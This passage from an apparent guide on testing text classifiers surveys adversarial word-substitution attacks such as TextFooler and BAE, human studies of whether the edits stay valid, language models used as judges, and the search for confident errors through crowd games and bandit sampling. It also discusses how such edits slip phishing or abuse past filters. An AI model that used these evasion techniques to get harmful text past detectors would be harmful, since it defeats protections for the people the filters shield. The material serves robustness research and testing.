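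Whether a classifier's prediction is wrong depends only on the label, so "neatest" produced a real failing case. The other three requirements affect what the developer can learn from the failure. The developer knows that the classifier treats two equivalent texts differently if the edit preserved the meaning, but otherwise the classifier may have failed because the new text is harder. Chen and colleagues' 2023 definition takes a middle position, requiring an edit to preserve the label and the meaning of the part of the text that determines it.

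### Security tests and tests of ordinary use

A security test checks whether someone can deliberately get a text past the classifier. What the text must look like depends on what that person wants. An insult can be full of odd characters as long as its target understands it. Morris and colleagues mention people who share illegal copies of documents. The readers of those copies know that somebody has altered the file and don't care. But a student who wants to fool a plagiarism checker needs correct grammar.

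Researchers disagree somewhat about whether a misclassified edit should count as a failure when the text is clumsy. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, argue that an attack aimed at people has to convince them. A phishing email in strange English or fake news about a "Donald Hobo" fails to do that, even if it gets past the detector. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, want security research to start from the goals of real attackers, whom they simulate with simple rules. I think each position is right for a different kind of classifier. Testers of an abuse filter should count misclassified edits even when the text is clumsy, because abusers write that way, while testers of a phishing filter should ask whether the message would still deceive anyone.

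A test of ordinary use checks whether the classifier will misread what its users write. The edited text should therefore be something a user would plausibly write, but it need not be grammatical, since users often make mistakes. "Gargantuan character interaction" is grammatical, but hardly any reviewer would write it, so a failure on it is weak evidence about everyday performance. In their 2023 framework, Chen and colleagues label each kind of edit by who is likely to produce it. They attribute synonyms and changed word endings to ordinary users, irrelevant sentences added at the end to attackers, and typos to both.

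### How often readers keep the label

Dyrmishi and colleagues ran the largest of the human studies. They used nine word-replacement programs to attack sentiment classifiers for film and business reviews, and recruited 378 people to judge the edited texts. In the first part of the questionnaire, each participant saw five edited and five unedited texts of up to 50 words, in mixed order and never two versions of the same text. Participants gave 71.9% of the edited texts the original text's label, and 88.8% of the unedited texts their dataset label. Ordinary disagreement with the dataset's labels may therefore account for about 11 of the 28 percentage points of edited texts counted as "invalid".

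Mozes and colleagues compared people with four programs at fooling a classifier. They asked 43 crowd workers to edit 170 film reviews by replacing single words, without changing the sentiment or breaking the grammar. The workers could see which words most affected the classifier's prediction and how each change altered it. They fooled the classifier on 49% of the reviews, while TextFooler, one of the programs, fooled it on 99%. Other people then judged that 58% of the workers' successful edits had kept the original sentiment, compared with 82% to 93% for the programs.

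So people were not better at this than the best programs, even though they knew what the words meant. When the same workers could change words without regard to meaning or grammar, they succeeded on 86% of reviews, which suggests that the constraints made the task hard. Some workers probably gave up on preserving the sentiment when harmless synonyms did not work. People needed far fewer attempts than the programs, about 11 queries per success that kept the sentiment, against 515 for TextFooler and roughly 141,000 for a particle swarm search. This comparison favors the people because their count leaves out the queries used to choose which words to highlight, roughly one for each word in the review.

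The sentiment figures are probably somewhat too high for both people and programs, because Mozes and colleagues left out 80 texts whose average rating was exactly in the middle of the scale. An edit that makes a clear review ambiguous has arguably failed to preserve its label.

### How often readers think the meaning survived

Morris and colleagues asked people to rate whether the changes preserved a passage's meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28 and those of a genetic algorithm averaged 2.70, both below the minimum of 4 ("agree") that the researchers had proposed.

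In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) had crowd workers rate individual word substitutions on a scale from 1 to 7. For each of four programs, the workers judged 100 pairs of words in isolation and another 100 within a short stretch of the text, with the changed word highlighted. TextFooler did best, but only 24% of its substitutions shown in context averaged above 5 ("somewhat agree").

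Most edited texts contain several substitutions, and Hauser and colleagues count a text as valid only if every one of them is acceptable. If a share q of substitutions is acceptable, and p(i) is the share of successful texts with i substitutions, their estimate of the valid share is

p(1)q + p(2)q² + p(3)q³ + …

With q = 0.24, a text has a 24% chance of being valid after one substitution, 6% after two, and 1% after three. Across all numbers of substitutions, the estimated share of valid texts was about 4% for TextFooler and 1% for BAE. The claim that 96% to 99% of successful attacks do not preserve meaning is based on these estimates.

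The formula assumes that the quality of one substitution is independent of the others in the same text. If good substitutes cluster in certain texts, the true share is higher, up to 24% for TextFooler. Hauser and colleagues think their estimate is, if anything, too high, because a reader who sees several changes at once is less likely to say that the meaning survived. They did not ask anyone to rate whole texts, so it remains unclear whether the estimate is too high or too low.

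The studies give very different pictures of the same programs:

| Program | Label kept, short reviews (Dyrmishi and colleagues) | Label kept, film reviews (Mozes and colleagues) | Single substitutions that keep the meaning (Hauser and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 93% | 24% |
| Genetic algorithm, faster version | 84.2% | 86% | not tested |
| PWWS (WordNet synonyms) | 74.8% | not tested | 13% |
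| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | not tested | 7% |
| Particle swarm | 63.5% | 82% | not tested |
| BAE | 55.4% | 82% | 3% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | not tested | not tested |

Much of the difference between the label columns and the meaning column comes from the question readers were asked. A reader can reject "neatest" as a substitute for "dullest" and still see that the review is negative. Longer reviews also contain more evidence for the original label, which may be why BAE did so much better in Mozes and colleagues' study. Hauser and colleagues add that people who are shown two long, nearly identical documents and asked whether they are similar will often say yes without examining the changed word.

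The 55.4% for BAE and CLARE is close to what guessing between two labels would give. BAE, CLARE and BERT-Attack all take their candidates from a masked language model, which can suggest opposites as readily as synonyms. A fluency filter like the one that more than halved TextFooler's success rate would not catch the opposites. Fazla and colleagues' attack also used a masked language model, and human judges said that 63% of the sampled texts had changed their meaning and 30% were nonsense.

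CLARE's poor result conflicts with earlier evidence. In its developers' comparison, judges preferred its edits to TextFooler's, and Xu and colleagues found that 83% of the film reviews it edited kept their label. The developers' comparison used news topics, and losing a few words is less likely to change a text's topic than its sentiment. That may explain the judges' preference but not the film-review figure, so a tester should not rely on a validity rate from someone else's sample.

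### Whether readers notice the edit

Participants in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study judged 60.3% of the edited texts to be computer-altered, and 21.4% of the unedited ones. When they suspected a text, they identified 45% of the words the program had changed. In an earlier and much smaller survey, Morris and colleagues' judges distinguished real film reviews from TextFooler's versions with 69.2% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The 23 readers in Liang and colleagues' study found only 2% of the changes in edited encyclopedia descriptions.

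The 60.3% is probably higher than it would be for the programs' typical output, because Dyrmishi and colleagues sampled texts evenly across levels of editing, up to 40% of the words changed, and readers were more suspicious of heavily edited texts. The 71.9% is not inflated in this way, since the share of changed words had no measurable effect on whether readers kept the label.

Participants called 73% of the edited texts computer-altered when they saw no grammatical errors, but only 45% when they saw some, perhaps because they expect people to make mistakes. Clarity of meaning mattered more, as they suspected 87% of the least clear texts and 26% of the clearest. An automatic grammar checker found errors in 17.7% of the edited texts, whereas people said the programs had introduced errors into 40.6%.

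Readers may find edits harder to spot in long, specialised texts. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) tested whether people could pick out research papers containing adversarial edits and then find the altered paragraph. Even readers who knew that a paper had been altered found synonym substitutions difficult to detect.

### Stricter filters

One response to these results is to tighten the constraints until the output satisfies people, as Morris and colleagues did with TextFooler. They raised the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5, in the version they tested, to 0.9. They also set the minimum similarity between the old and new texts to 0.98, up from its earlier level, and added a grammar checker. Average ratings for meaning rose to about 4 on all three datasets that people judged, and readers' accuracy at spotting altered film reviews fell from 69.2% to 58.8%.

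Across five datasets, the original program changed BERT's label for 85% to 95% of texts, and the strict version changed it for 5% to 15%. Most of the drop came from the limit on individual words, since removing that limit alone raised the success rate to between 53% and 87%. Removing the grammar checker made almost no difference. In one of the remaining failures, BERT correctly labelled "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative, but labelled it positive when "film" became "films".

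Morris and colleagues conclude that classifiers are fairly robust to synonym replacement that preserves meaning and grammar. Their result only partly supports this, because their strict filter also discards good edits. Hauser and colleagues found that judges accepted some substitutions well below the filter's thresholds of 0.9 and 0.98. The attack's success rate under the strict filter is therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate of how often a valid attack exists.

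Another weakness of filters is that they are programs too, and a search can exploit their mistakes. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) attacks the constraints directly. If a similarity measure fails to detect certain changes of meaning, a search that tries hundreds of candidates will tend to find some of those changes.

Huang and colleagues noticed that when two texts share nearly all their words, one bad substitution barely affects their overall similarity score. Their program, AEON, therefore also compares a window of five tokens around each change, and combines the lowest and the average similarity of these windows with that of the whole text. This helps with words whose meaning depends on context, such as "charged", which is a synonym of "indicted" in court but not for a phone. AEON did better than the other automatic measures they tested, but its area under the curve was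 only 0.742. This means that if it scores one edit that kept the meaning and one that didn't, it ranks them correctly about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

A tester can also choose edits that rarely change the correct label or the meaning of the part of the text that decides it. In 2023, Chen and colleagues had three annotators vote on whether edits preserved both, using 50 successful edits for each combination of edit type and intensity.

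| Edit | 5% changed | 10% changed | 30% changed | 50% changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed word endings | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Typos, one per changed word | 100% | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| Typos, with no limit per word | 96% | 94% | 26% | 6% |
| Words from a masked language model | 46% | 44% | 32% | 20% |
| Synonyms from dictionaries | 44% | 32% | 20% | 14% |

The percentages at the top refer to words, except for the unlimited typos, where they refer to characters. Similarity, grammar and perplexity scores did not consistently separate valid from invalid edits in this experiment, but the amount of change was a better guide. Chen and colleagues therefore measure a classifier's accuracy at several intensities, and the lightest counts for half of the final score, the next for a quarter, and so on. This works well for typos but not for synonyms, because more than half of the synonym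 edits were invalid even at the lightest intensity.

### Language models as judges

Because human review is slow and similarity scores are unreliable, recent papers often use a language model to check whether an edit is valid. *S1-Evo* (2026) used GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to check 400 successful attacks for whether the added content changed the correct answer under the task's rules. On average, the models labelled the correct answer as unchanged in 96.75% of cases. The question was well phrased because it separated the correct answer from the attacked model's output. But agreement between three language models does not establish that people would agree with them.

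*Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) measured this. Two people and a language model judged whether original and edited prompts were equivalent in 150 examples. The paper reports their agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two judges each call half the edits valid. They would agree on 50% by chance, so if they agree on 82%, κ is (0.82 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.64. The language model's κ was 0.68 with one annotator and 0.64 with the other, and the annotators' κ with each other was 0.63. The model could therefore replace either annotator about as well as the other annotator could. That is encouraging, but it also shows how often people disagree about equivalence. The annotators' κ was higher, at 0.79, when they judged whether an answer contained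 a hallucination.

*LBA* (2026), which presents a word-replacement program that needs only the target's labels, used GPT-4o to relabel texts edited by five programs. On short film reviews, GPT-4o agreed with the seed's label for 61% to 66% of the edited texts, compared with 91.5% of the originals. Ten volunteers who labelled edited reviews agreed with the seed's label for 63% to 70%. On longer reviews, agreement was far lower for one program than for the other four, both with GPT-4o and with the volunteers. But the volunteers saw edits made with a larger query budget, so their figures and GPT-4o's are not for the same texts.

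A language model that judges labels is also a classifier, so the edit may mislead it too. The attacks in *LBA* changed a GPT-4o model's predictions for 72% of short film reviews. Some of those changes were no doubt correct because the edit had changed the correct label, but a tester cannot tell which without asking people. It is safest to have people label a sample first and compare the model's labels with theirs. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) gives a statistical procedure for deciding whether a language model can replace human annotators on a given task.

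### From success rate to usable failing cases

Suppose a tester starts with 1,000 seed texts, the program changes the predicted label for 80% of them, and people find that 50% of those edited texts keep the seed's label. The tester has

1,000 × 0.80 × 0.50 = 400

usable failing cases, and another 400 false alarms. The valid success rate is 40%, half the rate that a paper would usually report. A weaker program with a success rate of 45% and a validity of 90% would give 405 usable cases with only 45 false alarms, which is a better result for less checking.

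The 40% is also a minimum for these seeds, because most programs stop at the first edit that changes the label. If that edit is invalid, a longer search might still find a valid one, so testers should continue the search on that seed rather than count the false alarm as evidence that the classifier handled it well.

Enforcing validity more strictly can greatly reduce the number of adversarial examples TextFooler produces. From 9,595 film reviews, the original program produced 7,382 adversarial examples and the strict version 825. The original would still yield more usable cases if more than about 11% of its output were valid, but someone would have to separate the valid cases from the rest.

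Validity also tends to fall as classifiers improve. If 100 of 1,000 edits change the true label, a classifier that is 90% accurate on both those 100 texts and the other 900 will correctly change its prediction on 90 of the first group and misclassify 90 of the second. The tester sees 180 changed predictions, half of them false alarms. If accuracy rises to 98%, there are 98 false alarms and only 18 real failures, so validity drops from 50% to 16%, even though the edits are the same.

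For this reason, a tester has to check validity on the edited texts that changed the prediction, not on all edited texts. In Mozes and colleagues' data, 90% of the human-made edits that left the classifier's label unchanged kept the text's sentiment, compared with 58% of those that changed the label. For BAE, the figures were 97% and 82%.

### Drawing a sample to check

Checking all 800 successes with three people each, at 30 seconds per judgement, takes 20 hours. A tester who only needs the validity rate can check a random sample. If half of a 100-text sample is valid, the 95% margin of error is about 9 percentage points, so roughly 330 to 470 of the 800 texts are usable. With 50 texts, as in each cell of Chen and colleagues' experiment, the margin is close to 14 points. A sample doesn't identify the valid cases outside it, so anyone who wants to retrain on those or show them to developers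 needs to check the remaining texts too.

If the successes come from several kinds of edit, the tester should sample each kind separately and weight the results by each kind's share of the successes. Suppose 600 of the 800 are synonym replacements, 40% of them valid, and 200 are misspellings, 80% of them valid. The overall rate is (600 × 0.40 + 200 × 0.80)/800 = 50%. A tester who checked 50 of each and took the plain average would get 60% and expect 480 valid cases instead of 400.

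Spreading a sample too thinly causes the opposite problem. *Beyond Global Scalars* (2026) covers 36 kinds of attack on detectors of AI-written text, and three people checked 300 of its text pairs, or about eight per kind. That is enough to estimate an overall rate but not to compare the attacks. The paper also cites the annotators' agreement, a kappa of 0.71, as confirmation that at least 92% of the rewrites stayed fluent and on topic. Agreement shows that the annotators applied similar standards, which does not confirm any particular rate. A text can also stay on topic while its label changes.

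The judges should first label the edited text on its own, without seeing the seed, its label or the classifier's prediction. If they know the old label, they are likely to look for reasons to keep it. The same batch should include unedited texts as a control. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that readers disputed 11% of the labels on unedited texts, and without that figure they could not have isolated the effect of the edits. If the edits must also preserve the meaning, the judges can then compare both versions, with the changes highlighted, and say whether each change does so. Challenge.AI uses crowd workers to validate texts, but judges for a specialised classifier may need to know the subject.

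Even careful judges will disagree about some texts. A majority vote among three judges settles the label for counting, but when the vote is split, a classifier's disagreement with the majority is weak evidence against it. It is better to report such texts separately than to count them as failures.

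## Rare inputs and confident errors

Small edits to existing texts rarely produce unusual kinds of writing. To find failures on these, a tester needs real examples and people to label them. The simplest method is to draw texts at random from what the classifier receives and check its answers, but finding failures on rare inputs this way requires checking a very large number of texts.

### The cost of a random sample

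Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011), in *Beat the Machine*, give the example of a firm that keeps advertisements off web pages with hate speech. Suppose 0.1% of pages are hateful, and the classifier is wrong about 5% of the hateful pages and 5% of the harmless ones. (The paper prints "95% error rate", but its arithmetic requires 95% accuracy.) The probability that a random page is a hateful one that the classifier missed is

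0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005

or one in 20,000. Among the same 20,000 pages there would be about 1,000 false alarms, meaning harmless pages that the classifier labels hateful (20,000 × 0.999 × 0.05).

The 20,000 is only an average, so a tester who checks that many pages still has a 37% chance of finding no missed page, and needs to check about 60,000 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. With three judges per page and 30 seconds per judgement, 20,000 pages take 500 hours. Skipping the pages that the classifier labels hateful saves little time, because it labels about 95% of all pages harmless.

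Some kinds of hate speech are much rarer still. Attenberg and colleagues report coming across hatred of dwarves and of data miners. If one such kind makes up 1% of hateful pages and the classifier misses all of it, a random sample contains one example per 100,000 pages. Usually nobody tells the firm about the hateful pages its classifier missed, whereas a bank eventually learns of card fraud because the customer complains.

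Better sampling can greatly reduce the number of labels needed to estimate how often a classifier fails. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) describes a classifier that finds the few paragraphs about wages in a large collection. Its developers divided the paragraphs into ten groups, sampled from every group, and weighted the results to match the whole collection. This reduced the spread of their estimates of recall (the share of wage paragraphs that the classifier finds) from 0.034 to 0.014. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, also favor likely errors when sampling within each group. With 100 labels on a set of handwritten digits, their estimate's mean squared error was about one-ninth that of random sampling, but they did not test the method on text.

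These methods estimate a rate, which is a different task from finding individual errors. Sampling that favours texts on which the classifier has low confidence seldom selects confident errors. The weights correct the estimated rate for this, but the tester still sees few confident errors.

### Known and unknown unknowns

Attenberg and colleagues use two terms from Donald Rumsfeld to distinguish errors by the classifier's confidence. Known unknowns are errors made with low confidence, which gives the developer some warning, while unknown unknowns are errors made with high confidence.

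Many organisations use a model's confidence to decide which cases people should review. *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* (Aroyo and Paritosh, 2021) describes the usual arrangement, in which a person checks a photo only if the model is uncertain whether it shows a cat. As a result, nobody reviews the errors that the model makes with high confidence.

Testers often choose texts in the same way, by labelling those with the lowest confidence first. This is called uncertainty sampling. Suppose a classifier has labelled 10,000 texts, 1,000 of them with a confidence of 0.60 and 9,000 with a confidence of 0.99. It is wrong about 400 of the first group and 180 of the second. A tester who can check 500 texts would find, on average:

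| Method | Errors at 0.60 | Errors at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 20 | 9 |
| Lowest confidence first | 200 | 0 |
| 250 texts from each group | 100 | 5 |

Uncertainty sampling finds by far the most errors but none of the confident ones. Even an equal split between the groups finds fewer confident errors than a random sample, because it uses half the labels on a group that contains only a tenth of the texts.

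The classifier in this example is also overconfident. At a confidence of 0.99, it should mislabel about 90 of the 9,000 texts, not 180. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 90% of the predictions it makes with a confidence of 0.9 are correct. In *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026) measured calibration for language models that label texts after seeing a few examples in the prompt. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 12.2 percentage points. A small network that adjusts the confidence based on the model's results for the prompt examples reduced the gap to 4.5 points.

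Poorly calibrated confidence can still be useful for ranking answers. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that several open models gave their correct answers higher confidence than their wrong ones in classification tasks, even though the confidence values were inaccurate. But the ranking can fail on unusual inputs. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Flash answered questions that could depend on a definition it had not been given. Its stated confidence separated right from wrong answers with an area under the curve of only 0.62, where guessing gives 0.5. For common words with a new meaning, the area was 0.46, which is below chance. The study tested question answering, not classification, but a sentiment classifier faces a similar problem when reviewers start using a familiar insult as praise.

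### Paying people to beat the machine

Attenberg and colleagues built a game called Beat the Machine to find unknown unknowns. In it, people looked for web pages that a classifier would misclassify. They recruited the players on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and changed the game's design several times.

In the first version, players submitted page addresses and received 1 cent for every five, plus up to 50 cents for each page that the classifier got wrong. Other people whom the researchers trusted decided the correct labels. Labeling took between a few minutes and a few hours, so players could not tell whether they were doing well.

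The second version showed the classifier's answer immediately. Players then decided whether to submit the page, and earned provisional points that became money once the judges confirmed the error. But they mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had labelled hateful, since these were much easier to find than hateful pages it had missed. Some players also cheated by submitting random pages and always claiming that the classifier was wrong.

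Attenberg and colleagues therefore split the game into two tasks, one for offensive pages that the classifier labels harmless and one for the reverse. The split also made cheating harder. In the first task, the system could immediately reject any page that the classifier clearly labelled offensive, because only pages labelled harmless could qualify.

The last change tied the reward to the classifier's confidence. Players earned the full 50 cents for an error the classifier made with nearly 100% confidence, and proportionally less for one it made with 75% confidence. They also received a small bonus for pages that the classifier labelled correctly but with low confidence, such as a hateful page that it rated only 60% likely to be hateful. Without the larger reward for confident errors, players would have had no reason to look beyond borderline pages.

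### How many errors the players found

The researchers tested two classifiers, one for hate speech and one for adult content. They compared the game with the usual check, a sample with equal numbers of pages from each confidence band. This baseline is stronger than a random sample because it includes more low-confidence pages, where errors are common.

For hate speech, 27% of the players' submissions were errors, compared with 9% of the pages in the sample. For adult content, the figures were 25% and 16%. A quarter of the errors found in the game were pages that the classifier had labelled harmless with 100% confidence, while most errors in the sample were borderline cases.

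The percentages somewhat overstate how efficient the players were. Players chose which pages to submit after seeing the classifier's answer, and the count leaves out the pages they looked at and rejected, while the baseline counts every page. A fairer comparison would use the total cost or working time per error, which the paper does not report. This objection applies less to the result for confident errors, since the baseline found few of them at all.

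### Whether the errors form patterns

An error that represents a whole kind of page is more useful to a developer than an error on one strange page. To see which sort the players had found, Attenberg and colleagues trained a new model, using only the errors, to separate the offensive pages that the original classifier had missed from the harmless pages that it had labelled offensive. If the errors were unrelated oddities, training on some of them would not help the new model classify the others.

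The new model did well on such errors, and better than a model trained the same way on pages from the baseline sample. Each model did poorly on the pages collected for the other. The players had therefore found systematic weaknesses that differed from those in the baseline sample.

Part of this regularity may come from the game's incentives. A player who earns 50 cents for one page has a good reason to submit ten more like it, and similar pages are easy to learn from. The test shows that the errors share patterns, but not how much of the web those patterns cover.

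### Bandit search in unlabelled text

Players have to find the pages as well as judge them. In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) used a program to do the searching and asked people only for labels. Their method needs a pool of unlabelled texts and black-box access to the classifier's labels and confidence. The developer picks a label that would be harmful to assign wrongly, such as "positive", and the program searches the texts to which the classifier gave this label with a confidence above 0.65.

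The program first divides these texts into groups that share features and have similar confidence. A short rule describes each group, for example "contains *plot* and does not contain *funny*". The program selects for rules that are short and produce compact, well-separated groups, and adds rules until every text belongs to a group.

The program then has to decide which group to sample next. This is known as a bandit problem, after a gambler choosing between slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown payouts. Drawing from the group with the most errors so far is tempting, but a group with few labels might be better. The method begins with one text from each group. After that, it adds a bonus to each group's average reward and samples the group with the highest total. In its basic form, the bonus is

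√(2 ln N / n)

where N is the number of texts labelled so far and n is the number from that group. Suppose the reward is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and people have labelled 20 texts from three groups:

| Group | Labelled | Errors | Average reward | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.77 | 1.17 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 0.00 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| C | 8 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.87 | 1.12 |

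The program has found no errors in group B, but it samples B next because the two texts checked so far provide little evidence about the group. If the next three texts from B are also correct, B's total drops to 1.12 and the program returns to A.

Lakkaraju and colleagues made two adjustments. They subtracted a small penalty for longer texts, which take more time to read. They also gave old results less weight as a group shrank, because each error found leaves one fewer to find. A result from when a group had 50 unlabelled texts gets a weight of 40/50 = 0.8 once 40 remain.

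They tested the method on film-review sentences, objective and subjective sentences, Amazon reviews, and images. The budget was 20% of the texts in the search. When all the methods used the same groups, their bandit came closer to the best possible choices than the alternatives on both sets of sentences, but an existing bandit method did slightly better on the Amazon reviews.

The method depends on the assumptions that confident errors cluster and that the available features can describe the clusters. The tests on sentences made the first assumption easy to satisfy, because the researchers had created the errors by removing whole subgroups of sentences from the training data. In the more realistic Amazon test, the classifier was trained on reviews of electronics and tested on reviews of books.

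### The standardized discovery ratio

Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, object to counting every error above a threshold such as 0.65. A calibrated classifier is wrong about 35% of the time at that confidence, so a search can collect many such errors without revealing anything that the confidence did not already indicate. They propose to divide the number of errors found by the number that the confidence predicts:

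standardized discovery ratio = errors found / sum of (1 − confidence) over all texts checked

The ratio of actual to expected errors is adapted from the standardized mortality ratio in medicine, which compares the deaths in a group of patients with the number expected from their initial risk. Suppose a tester checks five texts with confidences of 0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70, and two of the predictions are wrong. The expected number of errors is the sum of one minus each confidence, or 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.75, so the ratio is 2/0.75, or about 2.7.

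Comparing searches by the ratio of errors found to errors expected can reverse a comparison based on counts. A search that checks 100 texts at a confidence of 0.70 should find about 30 errors, so if it finds 30, its ratio is 1. A search that checks 100 texts at 0.98 should find about 2, so if it finds 10, its ratio is 5. The second search finds fewer errors but gives more information about where the confidence is misleading.

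A tester should compare the ratio with that of a random sample from the same pool, because a ratio above 1 does not prove that the search finds errors better than random sampling. In the earlier example with 10,000 texts, the classifier made 180 errors at a confidence of 0.99 instead of the expected 90, so random draws from that group would also give a ratio of about 2. The ratio is also unstable at very high confidence. One error in ten texts at a confidence of 0.999 gives a ratio of 100, and at a confidence of exactly 1 the ratio is undefined because the expected number of errors is zero.

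The bandit search looks less impressive by this measure. Maurer and Bennette compared it with three other searches, including one that took the least certain texts above the threshold. All four did about equally well on the two sets of short film-related sentences. In *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (Bennette, Maurer and Sisti, 2020), the bandit search and random sampling both had ratios close to 1 on two of three image datasets and near 2 on the third, where the classifier was very overconfident.

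The 2020 paper also introduced a search that uses perturbations. It first checks the images whose predicted label changes after a smaller edit than is usual for images classified with similar confidence. On photos of cats and dogs, the first 20 images it chose contained four times as many errors as expected from the classifier's confidence.

The evidence for text is weaker. *Generalized Adversarial Distances to Efficiently Discover Classifier Errors* (Bennette, Dufek and colleagues, 2021) extended the search to other kinds of data. On one of the two sets of film-related sentences, the extended search had a ratio of about 1, and the bandit, random sampling and the other methods had ratios below 1. The classifier was hardly overconfident for the label in question, so there was little for any search to find. The classifier also represented each sentence by ten numbers, and the search perturbed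 those numbers instead of the words.

### Finding groups of errors

Recent papers often study "error slices" instead of single errors. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines a slice as a group of inputs coherent enough to interpret, with an error rate clearly above the overall rate. An example is a set of reviews in a dialect that a sentiment classifier misreads. Most methods for finding slices were developed for images, and *BehaviorBox* (2025) notes that earlier work covered only a few language tasks, such as sentiment analysis.

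*Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) tests one approach on toxic comments. A person marks a few comments as belonging to a slice, and a small classifier learns to recognise others from the internal numbers that the language model Llama 3.1 computes for each comment. The person then reviews the comments that the small classifier is least certain about, a method called uncertainty sampling. It works here because the uncertainty is about which comments belong to the slice, not about whether the target classifier is right.

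For slices defined by identity, such as comments about women or Christians, a few hundred labels were enough for high accuracy. Slices defined by readers' reactions, such as "sad" or "disagree", were harder, probably because their comments share less vocabulary. For "disagree", the best version reached 85.8% accuracy with 250 labels out of 12,504. Accuracy can overstate performance on a small slice, since a program that always answers "not in the slice" can also score well.

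People had also defined the slices here beforehand, so the study shows how easily a tester can collect more examples from a suspected group but doesn't show that a program can discover an unsuspected one. Discovery is harder to evaluate. *HiBug2* (2025) points out that the field has no standard evaluation and that error slices have no ground truth, because different people may describe the same errors differently.

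### Errors outside the pool

Bandit searches and slice methods, however good, can find only errors that are in the pool. If a kind of text makes up one in 100,000 of the texts users will write, a random pool of 10,000 texts has a 90% chance of containing none of it. Players of Beat the Machine could search the whole web, but they found only what they thought to look for.

New texts can fill some of the gaps. In Challenge.AI, crowd workers write texts for specified categories. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* combines people and programs in a search. A program approximates the classifier's confident predictions with readable rules, and a bandit algorithm picks a promising rule to show to a worker, who writes a text that fits the rule but should have a different label. If the rule were "reviews containing *waste* are negative", the worker could write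 "not a minute of this film is a waste". On three datasets, this method found unknown unknowns more efficiently than earlier methods.

*Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data* (Lippmann, Spaan and Yang, 2025) starts from known confident errors. A person or a language model suggests why an error happened, proposes a different cause that might produce errors nobody has seen yet, and writes new texts for both. In one example, a classifier labelled a text containing "I'm honestly so dejected" as positive with a confidence of 0.94. The first explanation was that the classifier had trouble with less common words for sadness, and a later text included "despairing" as a test.

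To test whether these guesses were useful, the researchers added the new texts to the training data of two older models, BERT and Llama 2. Confident errors fell by an average of 23% with texts from a language model and 22% with texts from people. Adding the known errors with their correct labels reduced confident errors by only 7% to 9%. The language model's texts cost $46, and the people's cost $1,072. But people sometimes noticed things the model missed, for example that changing "June 15" to "John 15" turns a date into a Bible reference.

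Lippmann and colleagues counted errors on texts edited by TextFooler and DeepWordBug. They inspected 100 edited texts and found none whose correct label had changed. That is surprising, because readers in the studies described earlier gave 7% to 14% of TextFooler's edited reviews a different label from the original. Some of the "confident errors" may therefore have been correct predictions.

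## Collecting corner cases from people

Players of Beat the Machine could submit any page that the classifier got wrong. Challenge.AI, the 2018 system from Fu and colleagues, also pays people to find errors, but developers first specify what kind of text they want. Crowd workers then write sentences of that kind, other workers check them, and the developers read the confirmed errors and decide what to ask for next. Fu and colleagues tried this on a sentiment classifier that labels sentences as positive, neutral or negative. One of the five developers they interviewed had built the classifier.

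### Naming a category

To give the developers a starting point, the researchers ran the classifier on 12,284 labelled tweets. They put 200 randomly chosen errors into a spreadsheet with an empty column for categories, and each developer spent about 40 minutes looking for patterns. One noticed that the classifier had labelled a tweet about a "shout out" to an education charity as negative, and guessed that it did not recognise the phrase. Another asked whether any sentences contained both positive and negative words, since models often fail to identify which of the two matters.

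These sessions produced two requests. "Subtle sentiment cues" covers sentences that are positive or negative but give only slight signs of it, and "mixed sentiment" covers sentences with signs of both.

### Writing against the live classifier

A worker who accepts the task sees a description of the category, a few examples and an empty text box. The worker types a sentence of at least five words, and the system shows the classifier's label and confidence. If the label is wrong, the worker clicks "I win" and enters the correct label. Otherwise the worker can try again or give up.

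Some of the workers also had two aids. The box already contained a sentence that the classifier had misclassified, which they could edit. After each attempt, the system coloured the words to show which sentiment each had pushed the classifier towards. The colours come from LIME, described earlier, which queries a classifier on versions of a text with words missing.

In one of the paper's illustrations, a worker writes "Crowdsourcing is an excellent approach to utilize human intelligence". The classifier correctly labels it "positive", and the colours show that "excellent" was the main reason. The worker changes that word to "effective", and the label becomes "neutral". This win is doubtful because the weaker word also makes the sentence itself more neutral. In another illustration, the classifier labels the sarcastic "30 minutes to get a cup of tea, very good job" as positive. The colours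 highlight "very good", so the worker replaces "good" with "excellent" and then "impressive", and wins each time. These are real errors, but all three versions show the developer the same one.

### Checking the claims

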